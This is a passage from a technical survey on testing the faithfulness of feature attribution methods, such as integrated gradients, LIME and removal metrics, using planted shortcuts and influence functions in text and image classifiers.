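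A failure is therefore informative only if the trained and random models use different features and the similarity measure keeps the signs of the scores. It then shows that the method cannot reveal what the trained model has learned. A pass shows only that the scores depend on the weights. A heat-map that always gave the credit for "8/10" to the word after it could easily pass. The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and compares absolute scores, a choice that Sundararajan and Taly had criticised.

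### Changes that should make no difference

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether attributions stay the same under a change that the model cancels out. They added a constant vector $m$ to every input and adjusted the first layer's constants to compensate:

$$w^\top (x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b.$$

The two networks make identical predictions for corresponding inputs and have identical gradients, so plain gradients passed. Integrated gradients failed with a baseline of zeros but passed with a black image as the baseline, where black is the lowest pixel value in the data.

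An example with one feature shows why. Let $F(x) = x$, with input 1 and baseline 0, so the score is 1. Now subtract 1 from every input and use $G(u) = u + 1$. The input becomes 0, so the score is 0 if the baseline stays at 0, but still 1 if the baseline moves to −1 with the rest of the data. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern instead of a uniform shift, every baseline they tried for integrated gradients failed, but none of those baselines contained the pattern. A black image with the same pattern added would have given the original scores.

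The failure therefore reflects the choice of baseline more than the path or the gradients. It also matters when choosing a baseline for text. BERT adds a position vector to each word's embedding, so one could add a constant vector to all the word embeddings and subtract it from all the position vectors without changing any prediction. Scores computed with the mask token as the baseline would stay the same, because its embedding would shift with the other words. A zero baseline would not shift, so scores computed on the word embeddings could change a great deal. This counts against zero baselines independently of removal tests, in which they did slightly better than masks on RoBERTa.

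Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered the input and left the model unchanged. They looked for changes to photographs that a person could not see and that moved the highlighted area without affecting the predicted label. In one example, the highlights moved from a truck to a cloud above it. Even when the change was random noise, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000 on average. Integrated gradients was harder to disrupt than plain gradients or DeepLIFT.

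The scores that influence functions give to training examples were also vulnerable to deliberate changes in the test image. After such a change, on average only two of the image's five most influential training examples remained in the top five.

Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the attribution methods are broken. A gradient measures the slope at one point, so it should change if the slope is different at a neighbouring point. Unstable attributions can therefore correctly describe an erratic network. The instability still matters to someone searching for artefacts, because a highlight that disappears after a trivial edit is weak evidence of how the classifier treats reviews in general.

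An attribution method can also easily be stable without being accurate. One that always highlighted the first word would be perfectly stable. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, describes tests by Ding and Koehn in which similar scores across model configurations or controlled input changes count as evidence of faithfulness. But two models can make the same predictions for different reasons, in which case their scores should differ.

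These tests concern models that nobody has designed to deceive, but people can also train a model to produce misleading attributions.

### Removing the words that seem unimportant

Deleting the low-scoring words from a text should leave the ones that matter. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) scored words by gradient-times-input and repeatedly deleted the lowest-scoring word for as long as the prediction stayed the same. They shortened questions about a passage, questions about a picture, and the hypotheses of natural language inference examples, leaving the passages, pictures and premises intact.

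Very little text remained. One model, asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" about a passage on Nikola Tesla, gave the same correct answer when the question was reduced to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Searching for the shortest possible result cut the average length to 2.3 words for both kinds of question and 1.5 for hypotheses. People did much worse on the shortened text, with their accuracy falling from 76% to 28% on hypotheses that the premise implied.

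The scores could be faithful to the model even where they look wrong to a reader. In "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the method ranked "Broncos" as the least important word, although the passage also said where the other team practised. The model still answered correctly without the word, so the low score was accurate for that first deletion. But scores could also change sharply as words were deleted. In another question, deleting a single other word moved "advertisement" from most important to least important.

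Feng and colleagues blame much of this on overconfidence, since ordinary training never teaches a model to make low-confidence predictions on fragments. After they trained the models further to do so, the shortest questions about passages grew from an average of 2.3 words to 5.0, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions.

If a model confidently predicts "contradiction" when "dancing" is the only word left after the others are removed, it may have learned an artefact that links the word to the label. It may also be giving an arbitrary answer to an input unlike anything it was trained on. Counting how often "dancing" appears with that label in the training data would help to distinguish these explanations.

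### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most common removal scores for text come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. Let $s(x)$ be the model's probability for its predicted class, and let $R$ be a set of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest. Write $x^{\setminus R}$ for the text without those tokens and $x^R$ for those tokens alone. Then

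$$\mathrm{Comprehensiveness}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \mathrm{Sufficiency}(R) = s(x) - s(x^R).$$

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction weakens without the tokens. Low sufficiency is also good, because it means the tokens can support the prediction by themselves.

Suppose a review contains "great", "superb" and "8/10". A toy classifier starts from a probability of 0.5, adds 0.3 if the review has at least one word of praise, and 0.15 if it has a high rating. The full review gets 0.95.

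| Selected tokens | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 0.95 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| "8/10" | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| "great" and "superb" | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

If an explanation may select only one token, comprehensiveness favours "8/10" and sufficiency favours "great". Both results are correct, because deleting "great" has no effect while "superb" remains, but "great" alone supports the prediction better than "8/10" alone.

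Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between any two of three common criteria. The third is infidelity, which compares the change in output that the scores predict with the actual change, for perturbations $I$ drawn from some chosen distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big],$$

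where $\phi$ is the vector of scores. If the only perturbation is the one that moves the whole input to the baseline, every method that satisfies completeness has zero infidelity. Sarpong and Commey likewise note that such methods pass trivially when completeness itself is the test.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation is meant to show about the model, and that this should depend on the explanation's purpose. An artefact search aims to find tokens that the model uses, including those it could do without, which comprehensiveness can miss. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed ratings from film reviews, few predictions flipped, so an attribution method that correctly put the rating first would often have scored poorly on comprehensiveness.

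Studies also compute these metrics differently, so the numbers are comparable only within one study. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* counts changes of label instead of drops in probability, and defines sufficiency so that higher is better. By that count, removing both words of praise from the toy review has no effect, because a probability of 0.65 still gives the same label. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses drops in confidence for the top 10% to 50% of tokens. *DePass* (2025) proposes a new attribution method for language models and uses the two metrics to argue that this method outperforms older ones.

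### Training again after the removal

Madsen and colleagues propose counting an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes the model was trained to handle. Most text classifiers were not trained on shortened inputs, so removal tests on them do not meet this condition.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how serious the problem can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant. A network trained on normal photographs classified 0.5% of the altered ones correctly. A network trained on photographs altered in the same way classified 63.5% correctly, compared with 76.7% for networks trained and tested on normal photographs. Most of the first network's loss of accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar input rather than from missing information.

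Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), takes this into account by removing the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test picture, training new networks from scratch, and measuring how far accuracy falls. On three large image datasets, the rankings from plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random rankings. The only methods that clearly did better score many noisy copies of a picture, then either average the squared scores or take their variance.

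Integrated gradients also performed poorly in later experiments on small images. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) presented a similar result as evidence that satisfying axioms does not guarantee finding the important features.

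But the shape of the removed area matters, too. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, a paper they updated in 2026, compared two ways of removing pixels from photographs of birds, neither of which used any information about the model. The accuracy after retraining was:

| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 76% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
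| One random rectangle | 66% | 44% | 28% | 17% | 5% |

A network can infer much of the content of scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but it cannot do this for a missing block. Blurring a heat-map groups the pixels selected for removal into larger patches, and this improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. But blurring uses only the heat-map, so it adds no information about the model. Integrated gradients tends to produce grainy maps, which may explain part of its poor performance.

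ROAR also tests a different model from the one the scores explain. Suppose a classifier relies on ratings, and the attribution correctly ranks them first. A new classifier trained without the ratings can learn from the words of praise instead and may be nearly as accurate. The attribution would then fail the test even though it was right about the original classifier. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide a drop in accuracy, and recommend removing progressively larger shares of the features to reveal it.

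In 2021, Andreas Madsen and co-authors proposed a recursive version for text that computes new attributions after each round of masking and retraining. If the first round masks "great" and the new model relies on "superb" instead, "superb" can get the highest score and be masked in the next round. This handles redundancy better, but it moves even further from the original model, since each round's attributions explain a new one. A steep fall in accuracy is good evidence that the high-scoring words carried information about the label. When accuracy does not fall, the scores may be wrong, or the remaining words may contain the same information.

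### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues reported in 2022 that popular attribution methods often disagree about which features matter most to a given prediction, and that practitioners tend to settle these conflicts with ad hoc rules.

The methods can disagree without any of them being faulty. A gradient and an integrated gradient, for example, can have opposite signs and both be correct, because they describe different changes to the input. The tests also give conflicting results. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did poorly when the researchers randomised the model, but were clearly better than plain gradients, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients at predicting the effect of blurring parts of a picture. Several of the researchers had helped to invent LRP, but they had no such stake in guided backpropagation.

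Agreement between attribution methods isn't strong evidence that they are right when they share assumptions. For example, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input give nearly the same results on any model that is close to linear, so their agreement is weak evidence of how deleting a word would change the output. When methods disagree about a rating, editing the text and rerunning the model is a better way to resolve the disagreement than running a third method.

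### Failures of language models on real benchmarks

Most of these tests use short texts or pictures. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, asked whether attribution can explain the mistakes that language models make on standard benchmarks, with inputs of up to about 12,000 tokens on average. They explained the difference between two logits, one for the wrong token that the model produced and one for a better alternative:

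$$\Delta\ell = \ell(\text{wrong token}) - \ell(\text{better token}).$$

A positive score means that the input token pushed the model towards the mistake. Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP, a form of LRP adapted to the attention layers of language models.

The method needs a single token at which the answer went wrong. Four language models proposed the earliest such token, and people checked the proposals on which at least two agreed. Substituting the better token also had to put the answer back on a correct course, and $\Delta\ell$ had to be greater than 1. Few failures met all these conditions:

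| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Share with a usable pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

That is about 196 of 926 failures, or roughly one in five. Heat-maps revealed a likely cause for most of these on every benchmark except MATH. In one case, a user asked for a travel plan without commas, but a 0.6-billion-parameter model used a comma anyway. The word "commas" in the instruction had no negative score, so it did not make the comma less likely. In a 4-billion-parameter version of the model, the same word had a clearly negative score.

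Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained, even when the researchers traced the scores through the hidden layers. One model continued "$(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$" with a 0 instead of a 1. Every relevant number was in the input, so highlighting some of them would not show where the calculation went wrong. The strict conditions probably also excluded failures with no single decisive token, such as those that build up over several steps. The success rate on the selected cases therefore should not be generalised to all failures.

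The researchers relied partly on judgement to decide what counted as an explanation. They read the heat-maps and decided whether a relevant word had received too little weight, which assumes they knew which words the model should have used. Two of them checked the findings independently, but two people can agree on an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to the model. The masking experiments are better evidence, because hiding an average of about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to stop the model from making its mistake.

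Tan and colleagues also found that scores became more negative in larger models and later in training, and took this as a sign of genuine improvement rather than reliance on spurious cues. But part of the shift is unavoidable, because LRP scores add up at least roughly to the quantity they explain. When a model stops preferring the wrong token and $\Delta\ell$ becomes negative, the total score should fall whatever the reason. The distribution of the scores is more informative, since LRP assigned negative scores to the instruction itself in the larger models. Even so, a model could avoid commas in this travel plan because the user also asked for a Shakespearean style. Removing the ban on commas and running both models again would test that directly.

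## Tests with planted shortcuts

Editing a text and rerunning the classifier can show whether it relies on a suspected shortcut, but not whether an attribution method would have led researchers to suspect that shortcut. To test this, researchers need a model with a known shortcut. They can make one by inserting an artefact into the training data, training a model on that data and confirming that the model relies on the artefact. Then they check whether an attribution method ranks the artefact first.

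When experimenters plant a shortcut, they know which words matter before they compute any scores, a reference point that randomisation and removal tests lack.

### Making sure the model uses the shortcut

A test of attribution needs more than a planted artefact, because the model may ignore it. In 2020 Julius Adebayo and co-authors trained a network to tell dogs from birds, with the background always matching the animal. The network did well on backgrounds alone, so they took the background to be the right attribution. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found that a network trained on the same data could also do well on the animals alone. A heat-map that highlighted the dog might therefore have been correct. Zhou, Booth and colleagues object on similar grounds to an earlier image benchmark, from Yang and Kim's *Benchmarking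 Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019). In that benchmark, a foreground object that correlates with the label should receive a high score, even though the network could rely on the background instead.

Zhou and colleagues solve this problem by weakening every other clue. In a two-class dataset, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add a feature that matches the new label. A model that ignores the added feature has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, so a model that does clearly better must be using it. With $r = 0.5$, nothing else in the data helps predict the new label. On a test set of 200 examples, a model that guesses has less than one chance in $10^{40}$ of reaching 95% accuracy.

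A model can also use the absence of the planted feature. If a watermark appears only on positive images, an unmarked corner is evidence for the negative class, so Zhou and colleagues count scores in that corner as correct for both classes. Text usually has no equivalent of the empty corner, so if only positive reviews contain a planted word, a negative review has no word that a heat-map could highlight to show its absence.

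*XAI-Units* (2025) argues that the correct attribution derived from synthetic data may not match what an imperfectly trained model does. The accuracy bound removes most of this concern, though a model with 95% accuracy may still respond a little to irrelevant features. *XAI-Units* instead uses handcrafted models, for which the right attribution is certain, but these models may behave differently from trained networks.

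### Planted words in text classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted three kinds of shortcut in text. In the simplest, a single token, "#0" or "#1", determines the label. In the "token in context" version, these tokens determine the label only if another special token is present. In the "ordered pair" version, both tokens appear and their order determines the label, so "#0" before "#1" means label 0.

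The researchers copied random examples from a real dataset, inserted the tokens at random positions and set each label according to the rule. These synthetic examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single special tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that one token would not be a reliable clue by itself.

They used short film-review sentences (SST2), full IMDB reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not. They trained two models on each dataset: BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text one word at a time. Every model trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% on synthetic test texts, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

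For a shortcut of $k$ tokens, precision is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens that belong to the shortcut, averaged over the test texts. On IMDB, the results when explaining logits were:

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
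| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline (BERT) or unknown-word baseline (LSTM) | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
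| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

No method was best in every test. The L2 norm of the plain gradient was almost perfect on BERT, with a precision of at least 0.87 for all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, but on the LSTM it typically found only one token of a two-token shortcut. Gradient-times-input found every single-token shortcut on the LSTM but did poorly on BERT.

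Small choices in the calculation mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient instead of taking their norm cut the precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. For integrated gradients on BERT with single-token shortcuts, padding was the best baseline on SST2 (0.79, against 0.71 for masks), but masks were the best on IMDB (0.99, against 0.28 for padding). In the toxicity data, explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the mask baseline's precision for single tokens from 0.69 to 0.27. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 rarely changed the results.

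This makes comparisons based on default settings hard to interpret. *GECOBench* (2024), for instance, tests seven methods with their default parameters on versions of BERT, using sentences that control for gender. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had reported a precision of only 12–13% for feature attribution on single-token shortcuts in SST2, and Bastings and colleagues likewise blame averaging for this result.

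The mean ranks suggest that some of the signed scores failed because they gave the planted token the wrong sign. On SST2, gradient-times-input ranked the planted token first in 29% of texts, but the token's mean rank was 17, so its average rank in the other 71% must have been about 23. The texts averaged only about 20 tokens, though BERT splits some words into pieces, so in those texts the planted token must have been at or near the bottom, with an extreme score of the wrong sign. Ranking tokens by the absolute size of their scores would probably have found it.

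An L2 norm avoids this problem by ignoring signs. This test can hardly show the drawback of ignoring them, because the planted tokens are almost always the strongest evidence for the prediction. The result supports using the norm to find tokens that influence BERT's prediction, but not to determine whether they count for or against it.

On BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient-times-input in all nine cases, whether Bastings and colleagues used 100 steps or 1,000, and whether they explained logits or probabilities. They conclude that the extra steps make no difference. But identical precision is surprising for a nonlinear network, and the two methods gave different results on the LSTM. The match may come from the way the researchers computed the scores, so the zero-baseline figures need replication.

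The results for two-token shortcuts also rest on a weaker check. Every synthetic test text contains both special tokens, so a model that had learned to look only at "#0" or "#1" could score 100% on the "token in context" texts. The ordinary examples with a single special token make this less likely, but neither accuracy check rules it out. All the figures come from one training run per model, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

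### Attention and selected words

Zhou and colleagues applied their own design to 12,000 beer reviews. They assigned labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A bidirectional LSTM learned this rule with over 97% accuracy. They tested its attention weights, which determine how much each position contributes to the network's summary of the text, and measured the share of the total falling on a set of features $F$:

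$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}.$$

Only the articles carried any information about the label, so Zhou and colleagues expected a share close to 100%. In the first run it was 8.6%, barely above the 7.9% of words that were articles. The average over 11 runs was 10.3%.

In a harder version, the articles in the first half of a review matched the label and those in the second half were uninformative. The informative articles got 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points between runs. In one run, they got all of it. The researchers conclude that attention weights are not reliable attributions.

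However, an expected share near 100% is too strict for this network. The LSTM mixes information between neighbouring words before the network computes attention, so the position of "beer" in "the beer" can carry information about "the". The attention weights may correctly show which positions the network uses, but a user still cannot tell from them which word the information came from.

Rationale models, which combine a selector that picks out some words with a classifier that sees only those words, did better. When every article was informative, they selected articles almost perfectly, apart from one version that tended to pick the first few words of a review. When half the articles were uninformative, they selected some uninformative ones and missed some informative ones, especially when the researchers trained the selector by reinforcement learning. The design guarantees that the prediction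 depends only on the selected words, but not that every selected word affects it.

Zhou and colleagues also tested gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image), GradCAM, LIME and SHAP on photographs of birds. They did not test integrated gradients on these photographs. The planted shortcuts were watermarks, blurring, noise and changes in hue or brightness. None of the methods consistently assigned nearly all the credit to the altered region. SHAP came closest, assigning an average of 69% of the credit to regions that covered 40% of the image. The methods generally highlighted a watermark better than the place where one was missing.

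Before analysing a real model, they recommend training a similar model on data with a planted feature and checking that the chosen method reveals it. Bastings and colleagues' results support this advice, since a setting that works for one model or dataset can fail for another.

### Known and unknown signals

The researchers in these experiments know which artefact to look for, but someone inspecting a deployed model may not, and may never see an input that contains it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class.

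To confirm that a model relied on a signal, they added the signal to images the model had assigned to another class and measured how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the signal. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

Let $f_s$ be a spurious model and $f_n$ a normal one, and let $x_s$ be an input with the signal and $x_n$ one without. Write $E(f, x)$ for the explanation, $g$ for an ideal explanation that gives credit only to the signal, and $S$ for a measure of similarity. The three measures are:

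| Measure | Definition | A high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | $S(E(f_s, x_s), g)$ | The explanation reveals the signal when it is present. |
| Cause for concern | $S(E(f_s, x_n), E(f_n, x_n))$ | On clean inputs, the spurious model looks normal, so the user gets no warning. |
| False alarm | $S(E(f_n, x_s), E(f_s, x_s))$ | The normal model looks spurious when the signal is present. |

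For heat-maps, $S$ is a standard index of visual similarity between images. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. Integrated gradients got these values:

| Measure | Tag: hands | Tag: knees | Tag: dogs | Blur: hands | Blur: knees | Blur: dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
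| False alarm | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The heat-maps matched the ideal explanation much better for the visible tag than for the faint blur. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation showed the same contrast. However, the appendix also lists a similarity of 0.49 to the ground truth for integrated gradients on blurred hand X-rays. It uses a different name for the measure there and does not explain the discrepancy.

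Despite the good result for tags, a highlighted tag was poor evidence that a model depended on it. On dogs, the heat-maps of normal models had a similarity of 0.77 to the ideal tag-only explanation, almost as high as the 0.79 for models that relied on the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat-maps give no warning of unknown signals on clean images, but the evidence is less clear than that. Similarity values of 0.35 to 0.39 count as weak, so the two models' heat-maps did look different. We can't tell whether the difference would raise suspicion without knowing how much the heat-maps of two normal models differ.

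The researchers also tested TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept. The user defines the concept with example images, and a linear classifier finds the corresponding direction in the network's hidden layers. When the researchers tested for the planted concepts, TCAV detected reliance on tags and stripes but not on blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal models. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heat-maps.

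Influence functions gave a similar result for training examples. When the input contained the signal, more of the top-ranked training examples also contained it if the model was spurious, and this was true even for blur. But the user has to choose such an input and notice what the examples share. It is common to check whether the top-ranked examples belong to the same class as the input, but this can make a spurious model look better, because the signal occurs in only one class.

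In a final experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals but not others. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
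|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat-map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores clearly rejected the spurious model. The other explanations all still lowered its median rating from 4 to 3. However, participants shown influential examples gave normal models the same rating, so the drop does not show that they had detected the shortcut.

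Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, challenge these measures. They tested the measures on heat-maps of pure noise and got 0.965 for known-signal detection, close to the 1.0 for an ideal explanation. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the similarity index seems to depend heavily on how it is calculated.

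Cardozo and colleagues instead trained a classifier to tell from one explanation whether the model behind it was spurious. They used images of simple computer-generated shapes and trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models for each signal, holding some back for testing. Guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored 72–83% with heat-maps, 80–89% with influential examples and 71–74% with extracted concepts. With heat-maps of clean images from the affected class, it scored 84–90%. The explanations therefore contain traces of a shortcut even when the signal is absent, though people often cannot see them. But the classifier was trained on models with the same planted signal, so this does not show that anyone could find a signal they had never thought of.

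### Weaker shortcuts and natural bias in language models

Bastings and colleagues' synthetic texts made up one-sixth of the training data, and the planted token always matched the label. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) called such cases extreme in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* and planted much rarer shortcuts. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify excerpts from IMDB reviews, with one actor's name appearing only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones.

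When names appeared in just 0.3% of the training reviews, inserting the "negative" actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy on them from 84% to 54%, and inserting the "positive" actor into negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%. When 1% of the reviews contained a planted name, the model relied on it almost completely. Even when names appeared in only 0.1% of reviews and matched the label 80% of the time, inserting the wrong actor lowered accuracy by 4%.

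The rest of the review still mattered, so an accurate attribution did not have to rank the name first. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore checked whether the shortcut name scored higher, in absolute value, than a random name in the same review. LIME and their own method, Head-based Token Attribution, both separated the two names better than integrated gradients did. Head-based Token Attribution takes the class information carried by selected attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text) and traces it back to individual tokens.

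The new method has an advantage in this test because its inventors designed it after studying how GPT-2 processed these same names. But its account of the model has independent support, since switching off the attention heads it selected reduced the average loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6. The method was also better than LIME and integrated gradients at finding the rating "4/10", which nobody had planted.

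Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, studied natural bias in hate-speech detection rather than planted shortcuts. Their models included BERT, RoBERTa and larger language models prompted to classify comments. For each comment that mentioned a social group, the researchers replaced the group's name with others and measured how much the probability of the predicted class changed. They then checked whether this change correlated with the attribution score of the original group word.

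The best methods were occlusion, which removes a token and reruns the model, and L2 norms of gradient-based scores. Averaged scores did much worse, as they had on BERT's planted shortcuts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of getting the sign of each token's contribution right, which is consistent with the wrong signs in the earlier experiment. Occlusion has a built-in advantage, because removing a group word is very similar to swapping it.

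The researchers also asked language models to judge which predictions were biased. Qwen3-4B flagged only 86 of its own 4,000 predictions. Swapping the group changed those predictions by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, and the others by 2.6. Flagging the half of the predictions with the largest gradient norms worked far better, with average changes of 5.0 points in the flagged half and 0.1 in the rest. Part of this success may reflect the model's confidence, because when a probability is close to 0 or 1, its gradient is small and swapping a word hardly changes it.

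Swapping group words in a validation set was a simpler way to find the fairest of several models, and no attribution method consistently matched it. Attribution scores also became less informative in some models trained to give group words low scores. Gradient-based training of this kind reduced bias on several measures but made integrated gradients worse at revealing the remaining bias.

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models' statements about which information they relied on. A statement can omit information that influenced the answer or include information that did not. The paper counts these errors separately because a model could avoid all omissions by listing everything.

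### Are planted shortcuts too easy?

The planted token "#0" alone decided the label of a synthetic text, whereas a natural shortcut usually competes with genuine evidence, as a rating does with the words of a film review. A method that finds "#0" might therefore miss a rating such as "8/10". Precision often fell when Bastings and colleagues used pairs of tokens as shortcuts instead of single tokens, which suggests that a method that finds easy shortcuts will not reliably find harder ones.

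Failures are more informative, since a method that misses a token determining the label seems unlikely to find a weaker clue. This inference still needs some care, because Bastings and colleagues added their special tokens to the vocabulary, so the tokens' embeddings were learned only from the altered data. Methods that multiply a gradient by an embedding could treat these tokens differently from an ordinary word like "great". The actor names avoid this problem, and integrated gradients was still weaker than LIME in that test.

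None of the text experiments planted an abstract artefact such as word overlap. Bastings and colleagues left such patterns out because they doubt that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words. Their favourable results for gradient norms therefore apply only to shortcuts that consist of particular words.

Researchers could also build tests from natural shortcuts once they have confirmed that a model uses them. The features that Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed by rewriting inference examples are candidates. But when an example contains several of these features, their language model normally tries to remove them all at once. The resulting change shows that the tested model relies on something in the group, but not which word an attribution method should rank first.

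## Tracing a prediction to training examples: influence functions and retraining tests

Feature scores do not identify the training reviews that led a classifier to rely on ratings. Retraining without each example in turn would identify them, but the two-class version of SST2 has 6,920 training sentences, so this would take 6,920 training runs. Influence functions estimate the results of this retraining from a single trained model. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small datasets, and Koh and Liang adapted it to modern machine learning.

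### Changing the weight of one example

The idea is to change an example's weight slightly instead of deleting it. Let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over the $n$ training examples, which the trained parameters $\hat\theta$ minimise. Giving the example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the minimum to

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \big[R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)\big].$$

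At the new minimum, the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

We differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and then set $\epsilon = 0$. The first term gives the Hessian $H = \nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$, the matrix of second derivatives, multiplied by the rate at which the minimum moves. The second term leaves only $\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$. Therefore

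$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) = 0, \qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

By the chain rule, the influence of $z$ on the loss at a test example is

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Each training example has weight $1/n$ in the average, so deleting $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$. The estimated change in test loss is $-\mathcal{I}/n$, which is positive if $z$ supports the test example's label.

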